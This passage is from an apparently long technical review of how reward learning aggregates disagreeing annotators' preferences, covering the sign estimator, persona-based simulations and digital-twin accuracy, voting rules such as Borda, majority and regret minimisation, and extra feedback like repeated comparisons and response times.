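The difference e_h(y) − e_h(z) has to be symmetric, and symmetry for each response separately does not guarantee this. Suppose three groups of equal size have deviations of −1, 0 and 1 for y, and 0, 1 and −1 for z. Each set is symmetric, but the differences are −1, −1 and 2. If y is better by 0.1 on average, it still gets only 49% of the labels. In the linear model, Aouad and colleagues assume symmetry for the whole vector v, which rules out such cases.

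### Why a skewed population breaks the method

Aouad and colleagues begin with a population that shows how badly ordinary training can fail. Of the annotators, 70% value a response at 1 and the other 30% value it at −M, while everyone values the alternative at 0. If M is 3, the response has an average utility of −0.2, but it gets

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3) ≈ 0.526

of the labels. It keeps more than 51% however large M becomes, so the welfare loss from choosing it has no limit.

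The sign estimator makes the same mistake. With only two responses, it picks the one preferred in more labels, as ordinary training does. The population isn't symmetric, because many people mildly like one response and a few strongly dislike it. The college admissions example from Siththaranjan and colleagues has this structure, and so does the population of ties from the last section. The sign estimator therefore doesn't help in the cases where people worry most about majority rule. It corrects a different error, which arises when a reward model has to use one set of weights for many comparisons.

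The sign estimator also needs a lot of data. The bound on its angular error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes eight times as many labels. This is still much better than earlier estimators for equally general populations, whose rates get worse with every added feature.

### The simulation with 200 personas

The personas came from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. Aouad and colleagues chose 100 people to represent clusters of similar respondents and another 100 at random. The 43,834 response pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

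For each persona and pair of replies, GPT-4o-mini read a summary of the person's survey answers and chose the reply that would be more helpful to them. The researchers recorded the probability of each choice instead of a single answer. When a user complained about a mean boss, for example, one persona preferred the first reply with probability 0.85 and another was exactly indifferent. The probabilities for two random personas differed by 10 percentage points on average.

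The researchers then fitted a vector of 2,880 utilities to each persona's probabilities, using features from the last hidden layer of another language model, gpt-oss-20b. They treated these 200 vectors as the true utilities. To create the training data, they repeatedly drew a persona at random and generated noisy labels from its vector. The paper describes 4,000 simulated users with five pairs each, or 20,000 labels in total, but its main result uses 200,000.

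The sign estimator was compared with standard reward learning and with an algorithm that tracks who gave each label. That algorithm sorts users into two, three or five groups and fits a Bradley-Terry model to each. It then reassigns each user to the group whose model fits them best, and repeats the fitting and reassignment until the groups stop changing. Finally, it averages the groups' utilities.

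The researchers measured error by the angle between the fitted vector and the true average vector, and by the share of the 43,834 pairs that the two vectors order differently. They also increased the variance of utilities between personas to see how more disagreement affected each method.

| Variance between personas | Angle, standard | Angle, sign | Pairs misordered, standard | Pairs misordered, sign |
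|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

Aouad and colleagues describe the drop in misordered pairs as about 40%, but the first row gives 29%. Tracking individuals with two groups did better than standard training and better than using three or five groups. The sign estimator did best, although it ignored who gave each label.

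Neither the angle nor the share of misordered pairs measures welfare loss directly. The angle overstates the practical error. If feature differences were equally likely to point in any direction, an angle of 63° would misorder 35% of pairs, which is three times the actual figure. Much of the error must therefore lie in directions in which the responses hardly vary. The share of misordered pairs is closer to welfare but ignores the size of the utility gap in each pair, as in the tests by Shirali and colleagues.

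The simulation also provides little evidence about voting rules, because Borda and majority agree on separate pairs of responses. The difference between the two methods comes from the shared weights, the limited data and the details of training, including the learning rate, which was tuned separately for each method and was 100 times higher for the sign estimator.

The procedure doesn't require the 200 vectors to be symmetric, so Aouad and colleagues consider the result evidence that the method is robust. This is reasonable for these personas, but the rows with higher variance don't test the symmetry assumption further, because multiplying everyone's deviations by the same number leaves any skew unchanged. How well the result predicts the method's performance with real annotators depends on whether the personas reproduce the skew in people's preferences.

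### How closely personas match people

Aouad and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 88% for digital twins built from this dataset. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, explain that the raw accuracy was 72%, and that 88% is that figure divided by how accurately people reproduce their own answers when they retake the survey. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reconstructed the test and found that the twins reached 89.0% of people's own consistency, but that predicting the average human answer for everyone did better, at 92.6%.

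Peng and colleagues invited the people whom the twins simulate to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between people's answers and those of their twins averaged 0.20. On a scale where random answers score 0.629, twins with the full survey data scored 0.748, personas with only demographic data 0.746, and a language model without any personal data 0.734. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views.

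Ahn and colleagues analysed four datasets, including that one. They subtracted the average human answer from each person's answer and from the model's prediction, then checked how well the deviations matched. The predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in people's deviations. Random inconsistency in people's answers explains only part of this shortfall. When the Twin-2K-500 participants answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the variance in their deviations persisted. Most of this persistent variance was specific to the question, such as liking jazz more than most people do, and the twins captured about a tenth of it.

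In three of the four datasets, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was typically between 49% and 63% of the human one. In the fourth, a political survey, the simulated answers varied almost as much as the human ones. A study of trust in health care, *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), also found that twins' answers clustered near the centre of the scale. In the data from the 19 studies, the skewness of the simulated answers also correlated only 0.40 with the skewness of people's answers. When Ahn and colleagues only shifted and narrowed the human answers to match the twins, the correlation was 0.75, so narrowing alone doesn't explain the mismatch. This mismatch in skewness is a problem for testing the sign estimator, because skewness determines whether it works.

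Fine-tuning on human answers can restore the spread without making the personas more accurate. In the 19 studies, it raised the typical spread from 63% to 93% of the human level. But the model then captured less than half as much of people's question-specific preferences as before, and its average answers were further from the human ones.

Two studies tested personas on judging AI responses. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had 32 trained annotators judge pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The sign estimator's pairs also came from the helpfulness data. Language models then imitated each annotator after seeing examples of that annotator's judgments, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasoning. Annotators could choose either response or neutral, and the simulations matched about half of an individual's judgments. Using the human consensus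 as the prediction matched 77% to 80%. That baseline has an advantage if the annotator's own vote counts towards the consensus, since each conversation received only three judgments on average. Annotators who often departed from the consensus were harder to simulate.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four language models, and GPT-4o repeated the experiment in the role of each participant. The simulation roughly recovered the overall ranking of the models, but it predicted individual judgments far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones, and the order of presentation affected them more.

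These results are compatible, because an average is much easier to estimate than individual opinions. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) points out that simulating the individuals in a group requires the whole distribution of their judgments, whereas estimating the group's mean doesn't. Personas may therefore be good enough to identify which response people like best on average. Comparing voting rules requires much more than an average, since the rules give different results only when people disagree. Most of these tests used language models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of people's deviations than the older GPT-4.1.

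Common methods of validating language models as annotators can worsen the treatment of minorities. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a test that replaces a human annotator's labels with a language model's and checks whether agreement within the pool falls. Its simulations split ten annotators into two groups, from nine against one to five against five. A model that ignored the smaller group passed, even if it was somewhat noisier than the humans, while a model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed.

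### How simulation errors bias a comparison of rules

The worked example with 100 annotators shows what such errors can do. There, 55 annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A, with three different sets of utilities behind the rankings. Suppose a simulator gets the average utility of every response right but makes people too similar, so that each simulated utility is

u′_h(x) = ū(x) + k · (u_h(x) − ū(x)),

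with k below 1. At k = 0.6, close to the spread that Ahn and colleagues found for the twins, all 100 annotators rank the best response first in all three models. Every rule then has zero loss, and the simulation finds no difference between them.

The true compression may be milder, because the spread of human answers includes random inconsistency. A simulator that perfectly reproduced people's stable preferences and added no noise would have about 78% of the human spread. Relative to that, a spread of 58% gives a k of about 0.74. At this value, majority still fails in model 3 but not in model 1, and Borda no longer fails in model 2.

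The table gives the average losses a researcher would report for error-free labels, first with equal weights on the three models and then with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. It also includes two other kinds of error. In one, the simulator reproduces the distribution of utilities for each response but assigns those utilities to people at random. In the other, it treats 30% of the 45 annotators in the minority as members of the majority.

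| Simulated population | Majority, equal weights | Borda, equal weights | Majority, 0.2/0.6/0.2 | Borda, 0.2/0.6/0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.234 | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.270 |
| Deviations at 74% | 0.117 | 0 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Deviations at 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utilities assigned at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% of minority simulated as majority | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

With the second set of weights, majority is the better rule, but a simulation with deviations at 74% would favour Borda. Compression can therefore reverse a ranking of rules as well as hide it, and it tends to make every rule look safer than it is.

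Random assignment preserves the average and spread for each response exactly, yet it eliminates all the losses. Restoring the spread through fine-tuning is therefore not enough. A simulator must also reproduce which preferences occur together in one person, though it doesn't have to match views to specific real people.

If the simulation turns some of the minority into majority members, the simulated majority grows from 55% to 68.5%. Borda then picks A in all three models, as majority rule does, so the two rules tie.

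Compression would also hide the sign estimator's main weakness. In the population where 70% of annotators value a response at 1 and 30% value it at −3, the response's utility is negative on average, but it still gets 52.6% of the labels. If a simulator shrinks everyone's deviation from the average to 60% of its real size, the utilities become 0.52 and −1.88 and the response gets only 47.9%. The sign estimator would then choose correctly in the simulation even though it chooses wrongly for the real annotators.

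### Spending human labels where personas fail

A developer with some money for human labels could spend it on the people whom the personas represent worst. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this called welfare-aware preference acquisition. They start from the fact that a simulator is more accurate for some people than for others, so simulated labels can be good on average and still misrepresent certain people.

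A small language model first predicts how every persona would label every pair. Three larger models make their own predictions, and their average μ serves as an estimate of the true answer. If the small model gives one response a probability p, the estimated error of its label is

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

A persona's "supervision utility" U is one minus its average error, with human labels counted as error-free. The method repeatedly collects the label that adds most to a weighted sum of U^ρ/ρ over all personas, after adding 0.5 to each U. At ρ = 1, it maximises average accuracy. A lower ρ favours personas whose labels are less accurate. At ρ = −5, correcting an error of the same size counts about 1.6 times as much for a persona with U = 0.77 as for one with U = 0.87. Developers can also give extra weight to a group they consider especially important.

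The main experiments used four collections of personas with synthetic preferences. The researchers obtained true labels for 20% of the comparisons and chose a random 10% of the personas as the priority group. The next table shows the results for one collection, in percent.

| Source of labels | Average U | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All simulated | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
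| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| 20% chosen by the method, ρ = 1, no priority | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20% chosen by the method, ρ = −5, double priority | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Random selection removes a fifth of the total error, as expected. The method removes nearly half with the same number of labels, so it is good at finding the simulator's mistakes. Giving one group priority has a downside if nothing else protects the rest. At ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a group containing a tenth of the personas raised its score by 9 to 10 points across the four collections, but the group received more than a third of the labels and the average across all personas fell.

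Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the mixed labels. With ρ = −5 and double priority, the models recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought. That improvement was small, so although the method's lead over BAL-PM, an existing way to select labels, was about a quarter of the improvement, it was only 0.3 to 0.5 points. In a small test with 13 human raters, responses from a model trained with the method suited the personas about as well as those from a model trained on true labels.

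The "welfare" function that the method maximises measures how accurately people's preferences are recorded, not how good the trained model's responses are for anyone. The true labels were also synthetic, so the results show how to correct one simulation with another. With real annotators, the same approach could reveal whose preferences a simulator gets wrong before a researcher uses the simulator to compare rules.

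### Reweighting real annotators

Real annotators can also misrepresent a population, because the people who sign up differ from the model's future users. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies sortition, the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. It uses PRISM, the dataset of AI conversations that Kirk and colleagues later built on, with 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people. The lottery draws panels of 145 people that match American adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion, and gives people from scarce groups as good a chance of selection as possible.

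One version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the labels of a single panel, a second on everyone's labels with each person weighted by their chance of selection, and a third on everyone's labels without weights. GPT-5.2 then compared the models' answers to 3,000 questions, using principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. The panel model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted model beat it in 52.0%.

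Better representation probably does not explain the panel model's larger gain. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the panel objective averaged over all possible panels, so both represent the population equally well on average. The panel model may have benefited from an unusually good draw or from more intensive training. It had only 5,737 comparisons but the same number of training steps, so it went through its data about 20 times, while models trained on the full data went through theirs twice. Shorter training left the order of the models unchanged but narrowed the gaps somewhat. The weighted model's gain may also have a cause other than better representation, because its objective corrects for how many comparisons each person contributed, while the unweighted objective gives more weight to people who contributed more. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were based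 in the United States.

Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and other methods of combining GPT-5.2's rankings all put the models in the same order. This comparison used the methods to score the finished models and didn't test them on the annotators' labels.

Reweighting affects some rules more than others. In the worked example, pairwise majority picks A if the people who rank A, B, C have more than half of the total weight, but Borda requires more than two thirds. Suppose these people are 55% of the annotators but only 45% of the population. Reweighting then changes majority's choice from A to B, while Borda picks B either way. The switch to B removes a welfare loss of 0.45 in model 1 but creates a loss of 0.35 in model 2, because the new majority there barely cares which response it gets.

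## Choosing a rule when several utility models fit the same labels

Whether switching from A to B helps therefore depends on the utility model, and all three models in the example fit error-free comparisons equally well. A developer who can't tell which model is right still has to choose a response.

Implicit utilitarian voting deals with this by considering every set of utilities consistent with people's rankings. Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed the approach in 2006. Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues extended it from choosing one option to choosing several in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (2017). RoboVote, a not-for-profit website for group decisions, uses their method.

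### Regret and distortion over all consistent utilities

Caragiannis and colleagues assume that each voter's utilities are never negative, add up to 1 and follow the order of the voter's ranking. An option's maximum regret is the largest welfare loss that choosing it could cause under any such utilities. For an option y and n voters, it is

max over x of (1/n) · Σ 1/rankᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the voters who rank x above y, and rankᵢ(x) is the place of x in voter i's ranking. A voter's third choice, for example, can be worth at most 1/3, because the two options above it are worth at least as much. In the worst case, the voters who prefer x to y value x as highly as they can and y at 0, and everyone else values the two equally.

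The regret rule picks the option with the lowest maximum regret. The distortion rule minimises the largest ratio of best to achieved welfare, which for m options is

1 + m · (maximum regret of y) / (share of voters who rank y first).

The worked example gives these values:

| Response | Maximum regret | Maximum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 3.45 |
| B | 0.55 | 4.67 |
| C | 0.725 | unlimited |

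Both rules pick A, but they account only for populations in which everyone's utilities have the same total. That excludes Model 3, where utilities total 0.22 for each of the 55 people and 1.5 for each of the 45. Scaling each person's total to 1 would make A the best response in Model 3, with a welfare of 0.50 against 0.35 for B.

If each utility can instead be anything from 0 to 1, the maximum regret of y is the largest share of voters who prefer any single other option to y. The regret rule is then the same as minimax, one of the rules tested on the German survey. It needs only the vote shares for each pair, so a developer could apply it to pooled labels. This version also picks A, and when there are only two responses, both versions pick the one that the majority prefers.

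The regret and distortion rules can disagree when there is a good compromise. Suppose four equal camps have different favourites but all rank a fifth option second. The regret rule picks the fifth option because its maximum regret is 0.25, while each favourite's is at least 0.375. The distortion rule never picks an option that nobody ranks first, because everyone might value it at 0. If all utilities consistent with these rankings are equally likely, the compromise has an expected welfare of 0.26, compared with an average of 0.19 for the four favourites.

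### Tests of the two rules

Caragiannis and colleagues compared both rules with nine established ones, including plurality, Borda and Copeland, in simulated elections with 8 voters and 10 options. The rules chose between one and four winners, and each voter's utility for a set of winners was their utility for the one they liked best. The utilities came from three sources:

- random draws in which all utilities that add up to 1 were equally likely
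- Jester, a dataset in which more than 50,000 people rated 150 jokes
- real rankings, such as 5,000 people's rankings of 100 kinds of sushi, with random utilities that fit them.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulations per setting and measured regret and distortion on the utilities they had drawn, not on the worst possible ones. To their surprise, the regret rule beat the distortion rule in every experiment, even on average distortion. Judging by the four camps, this may be because the distortion rule gives up good compromises to avoid a choice that is worth almost nothing to anyone, which is rarely a danger with utilities like these. Average regret was generally below 0.1, although no rule that picks a single winner without randomising can guarantee regret below 0.5.

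The regret rule also beat all nine established rules except when choosing a single joke. That exception matters for reward models because it is the only single-winner test in which the preference strengths came from people.

The other two sources can't show that the regret rule is the best available. Boutilier and colleagues proved that a particular positional rule has the lowest average regret when all consistent utilities are equally likely, but Caragiannis and colleagues did not test it. With three options, this rule gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 points for first, second and third place. In the worked example, these points give B an expected welfare of 0.43 and A 0.39, so the rule picks B even though A has the lower maximum regret.

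### Averages, largest losses and comparisons that always hold

A researcher with a short list of utility models can average the losses with stated weights, minimise the largest loss, or report only the comparisons that come out the same in every model. The three models give these results:

| Method | Result | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | B | 0.15 on average |
| Average, weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | A | 0.14 on average |
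| Smallest largest loss, single response | A | at most 0.351 |
| Smallest largest loss, lottery allowed | A with probability 56%, B with 44% | at most 0.197 |
| Same in every model | B is better than C, but A and B are unranked | |

Averaging makes sense if a researcher has evidence for the weights from a source other than the comparison labels.

Minimising the largest loss amounts to averaging with the least favourable weights, although it appears to use none. Here, 0.197 is also the average loss of the better single response when model 2 has a weight of 0.44 and model 3 has a weight of 0.56. The method also depends on the scale of each model. If all utilities in model 2 were a quarter smaller, B's largest loss would be 0.34, and B would replace A as the safest single response.

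The third method needs neither weights nor a common scale across models, but it leaves the main question open. It can still compare two of the rules, since averaging rescaled ratings never loses more than pairwise majority in the three models and loses less in model 1. But a fourth model can change this result. If the utilities of the 45 in model 1 are divided by ten, A becomes the best response by 0.0145. Majority picks A, but averaging rescaled ratings still picks B because rescaling removes the change. If the list of models includes every utility profile that fits the rankings, one response is certain to be at least as good as another only if nobody prefers the other.

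### What anonymous comparisons cannot recover

Two papers from 2025 show that more comparisons would remove little of this uncertainty. Shirali and colleagues study direct alignment, a family of methods that includes DPO. They first ask which ways of combining people's utilities give a definite ranking of responses. Even if a developer knew all of one person's choice probabilities, the Bradley-Terry model would determine that person's utilities only up to an added constant. These constants don't affect a ranking by average utility, but they can change a ranking by the lowest utility or by the product of utilities. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of utilities avoid this problem.

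Anonymous labels don't determine the ranking by average utility either, as explained earlier. Training only on labels where all types of user agree avoids this problem, but it can discard most of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training loss of this kind that leads to the best policy must ignore the disagreements. If four types each chose at random between two responses, all four would agree only one time in eight. The alternative is to fit a reward model for each type, average the scores and relabel the data. This uses every label, but the developer has to know each annotator's type.

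With anonymous comparisons, the result also depends on which alternatives people see. Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew surveys. For 306 of them, changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top answer.

The problem can arise even when people agree. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat prompts as the voters and the strategies a model learned in pretraining as the options. Further training determines which strategy the model uses for which prompts, but the model can't distinguish every prompt, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them.

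Suppose, in an example like theirs, that a model can't tell three prompts apart. Strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on them, B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. C has the highest total but never comes first, and Borda and majority both pick A. If C were worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 instead, the comparisons would be the same, but A would have the highest total and would be the right choice. Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking is like C, because it makes a model more reliable overall but looks like wasted effort when the direct approach works.

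There is a proof that for any pretrained model with m strategies and any training method, some utilities make the best achievable result better than the trained model's by a factor of at least the order of √m. This holds even with unlimited error-free comparisons, provided that there are far more prompts than strategies or internal categories of prompt.

Errors in the labels may not help. In the worked example, errors at β = 5 removed every loss, but this depended on how the errors related to utility. If annotators instead prefer y to z with probability u(y)/(u(y) + u(z)), multiplying all utilities on one prompt by ten doesn't change the probabilities. The labels then contain no information about which prompts matter most, and the bound rises to the order of m. Zhao and colleagues add that developers usually can't verify which error model is correct. Some numerical feedback would help more.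 They cite a voting rule whose distortion stays below a constant if it can also query a number of utilities that grows only with (log m)².

### Repeated and linked comparisons

Some kinds of feedback can distinguish populations that ordinary labels cannot. For example, everyone in one population might be indifferent between responses y and z, while in another, half the annotators prefer y by 0.8 and half prefer z by 0.8. If each person gives one label, with errors as in the worked example (β = 5), the labels split evenly in both populations.

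Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that asking each person twice is enough to tell such populations apart. Count a label as 1 if it favours y and −1 if it favours z, and let m_h be the average label that annotator h would give over many repetitions. Then

Var(m_h) = Cov(first label, second label).

For a given annotator, the two labels are independent and each has mean m_h, so their expected product is m_h². Averaging this product over annotators and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the variance of m_h. The theorem requires stable preferences and independent errors in the two answers.

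In the indifferent population, people give the same answer twice 50% of the time, and the covariance is 0. In the divided population, each person picks their favourite 98% of the time, so their answers match 96% of the time and the covariance is 0.93. The method can mislead if people remember their first answer and repeat it, because an indifferent population would then look divided.

A covariance of zero is still ambiguous. Annotators may waver between the two responses, or they may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain separates these cases.

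The correction that Shirali and colleagues apply to DPO also relies on two labels from one person. It estimates the variance in utility differences by dividing the variance in people's choice probabilities by the squared slope of σ. The estimate is accurate only when disagreement is mild. In the divided population, it is 0.15, while the true variance is 0.64. This underestimate may help explain why they got better results with a stronger correction than the theory recommends.

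Asking each person to make two different comparisons can reveal more than asking them to repeat one. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) give each person a preference vector of length 1 and calculate utility as the dot product of that vector and a response's features. They assume that developers can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction and, in the basic case, that people make no errors. Two comparisons per person are then enough to identify the whole distribution of preference vectors. One comparison per person identifies average utility but not how widely utilities vary.

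With two features, for example, a population of two opposed camps splits evenly on every pair, and so does a population spread evenly over all directions. The two populations differ when each person answers two questions whose directions are 45° apart, chosen so that one camp prefers the first response in both. In the divided population, 50% of people choose the first response both times, compared with 37.5% in the spread-out population. The result for average utility doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because equal vector lengths mean that no one cares more than anyone else.

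Asking people to choose the best of three responses also shows how their preferences are linked. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that if utilities are jointly normal, these choices identify the means and correlations that pairwise labels cannot, up to a common shift and scale. Suppose three responses have equal means and variances, so that every pair splits evenly. If people's tastes for the three are independent, a third of the population prefers each one. If two responses are nearly identical and the third is independent of them, about half the population prefers the third and about a quarter prefers each of the others. When utilities are normal, pairwise majority already finds the response with the highest average utility, so best-of-three choices are more useful for predicting what a particular person will like than for finding that response.

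### Response times and strength of preference

People tend to answer faster when they care more. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate average utility from one anonymous label per person. In their model, noisy evidence accumulates at an average rate equal to the utility difference, and the annotator answers when it reaches b or −b. The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model, with β = 2b. At β = 5, people in the divided population would take about half as long to answer, on average, as indifferent people.

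Echenique and colleagues prove that if everyone has the same boundary, a suitable function of response time turns each choice into an unbiased estimate of that person's utility difference. The average of these estimates is correct for any distribution of preferences, including the earlier population in which 70% of annotators mildly like a response, 30% strongly dislike it, and most labels favour it despite an average utility of −0.2. In this model, the opponents would answer about a third faster on average than the supporters.

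The boundary can be estimated from the same data, so it need not be known in advance. In tests on simulated choices and on real choices between payments at different times, the method matched a version that was given the boundary, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased. The method is harder to apply to comparisons of long responses, because reading time could hide the effect and an unusually careful person would look almost indifferent. Standard alignment datasets also don't record response times yet.

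The three models in the worked example are harder to tell apart than the indifferent and divided populations, because each annotator ranks the options the same way in all three. Every row of the table except the last is for annotators who choose without error.

| Additional feedback | Models it separates |
|---|---|
| Annotator identity, two comparisons per person or best-of-three choices | none |
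| Ratings that each annotator stretches to fill the scale | 1 from 2 and 3 |
| Whether the preference between A and B is strong or slight | 2 from 1 and 3 |
| Raw ratings on a common scale | all three |
| Response times with a common boundary | all three |

Asking about preference strength is probably the easiest of the useful options, since some datasets already record it. Ge and colleagues find that one such question per person can replace two ordinary comparisons in their model. Suppose annotators call a preference strong if the utilities differ by more than 0.4. In models 1 and 3, all 45 who prefer B call their preference strong and none of the 55 who prefer A do. In model 2, the reverse is true. The developer can then choose the best response without knowing whether model 1 or model 3 is correct.

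This works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "strong". In model 2, the 45 prefer B by 0.1 and the 55 prefer A by 0.9. If the 45 called any preference strong and the 55 almost never used the word, their answers would look like those in model 1. The developer would choose B and lose 0.45.
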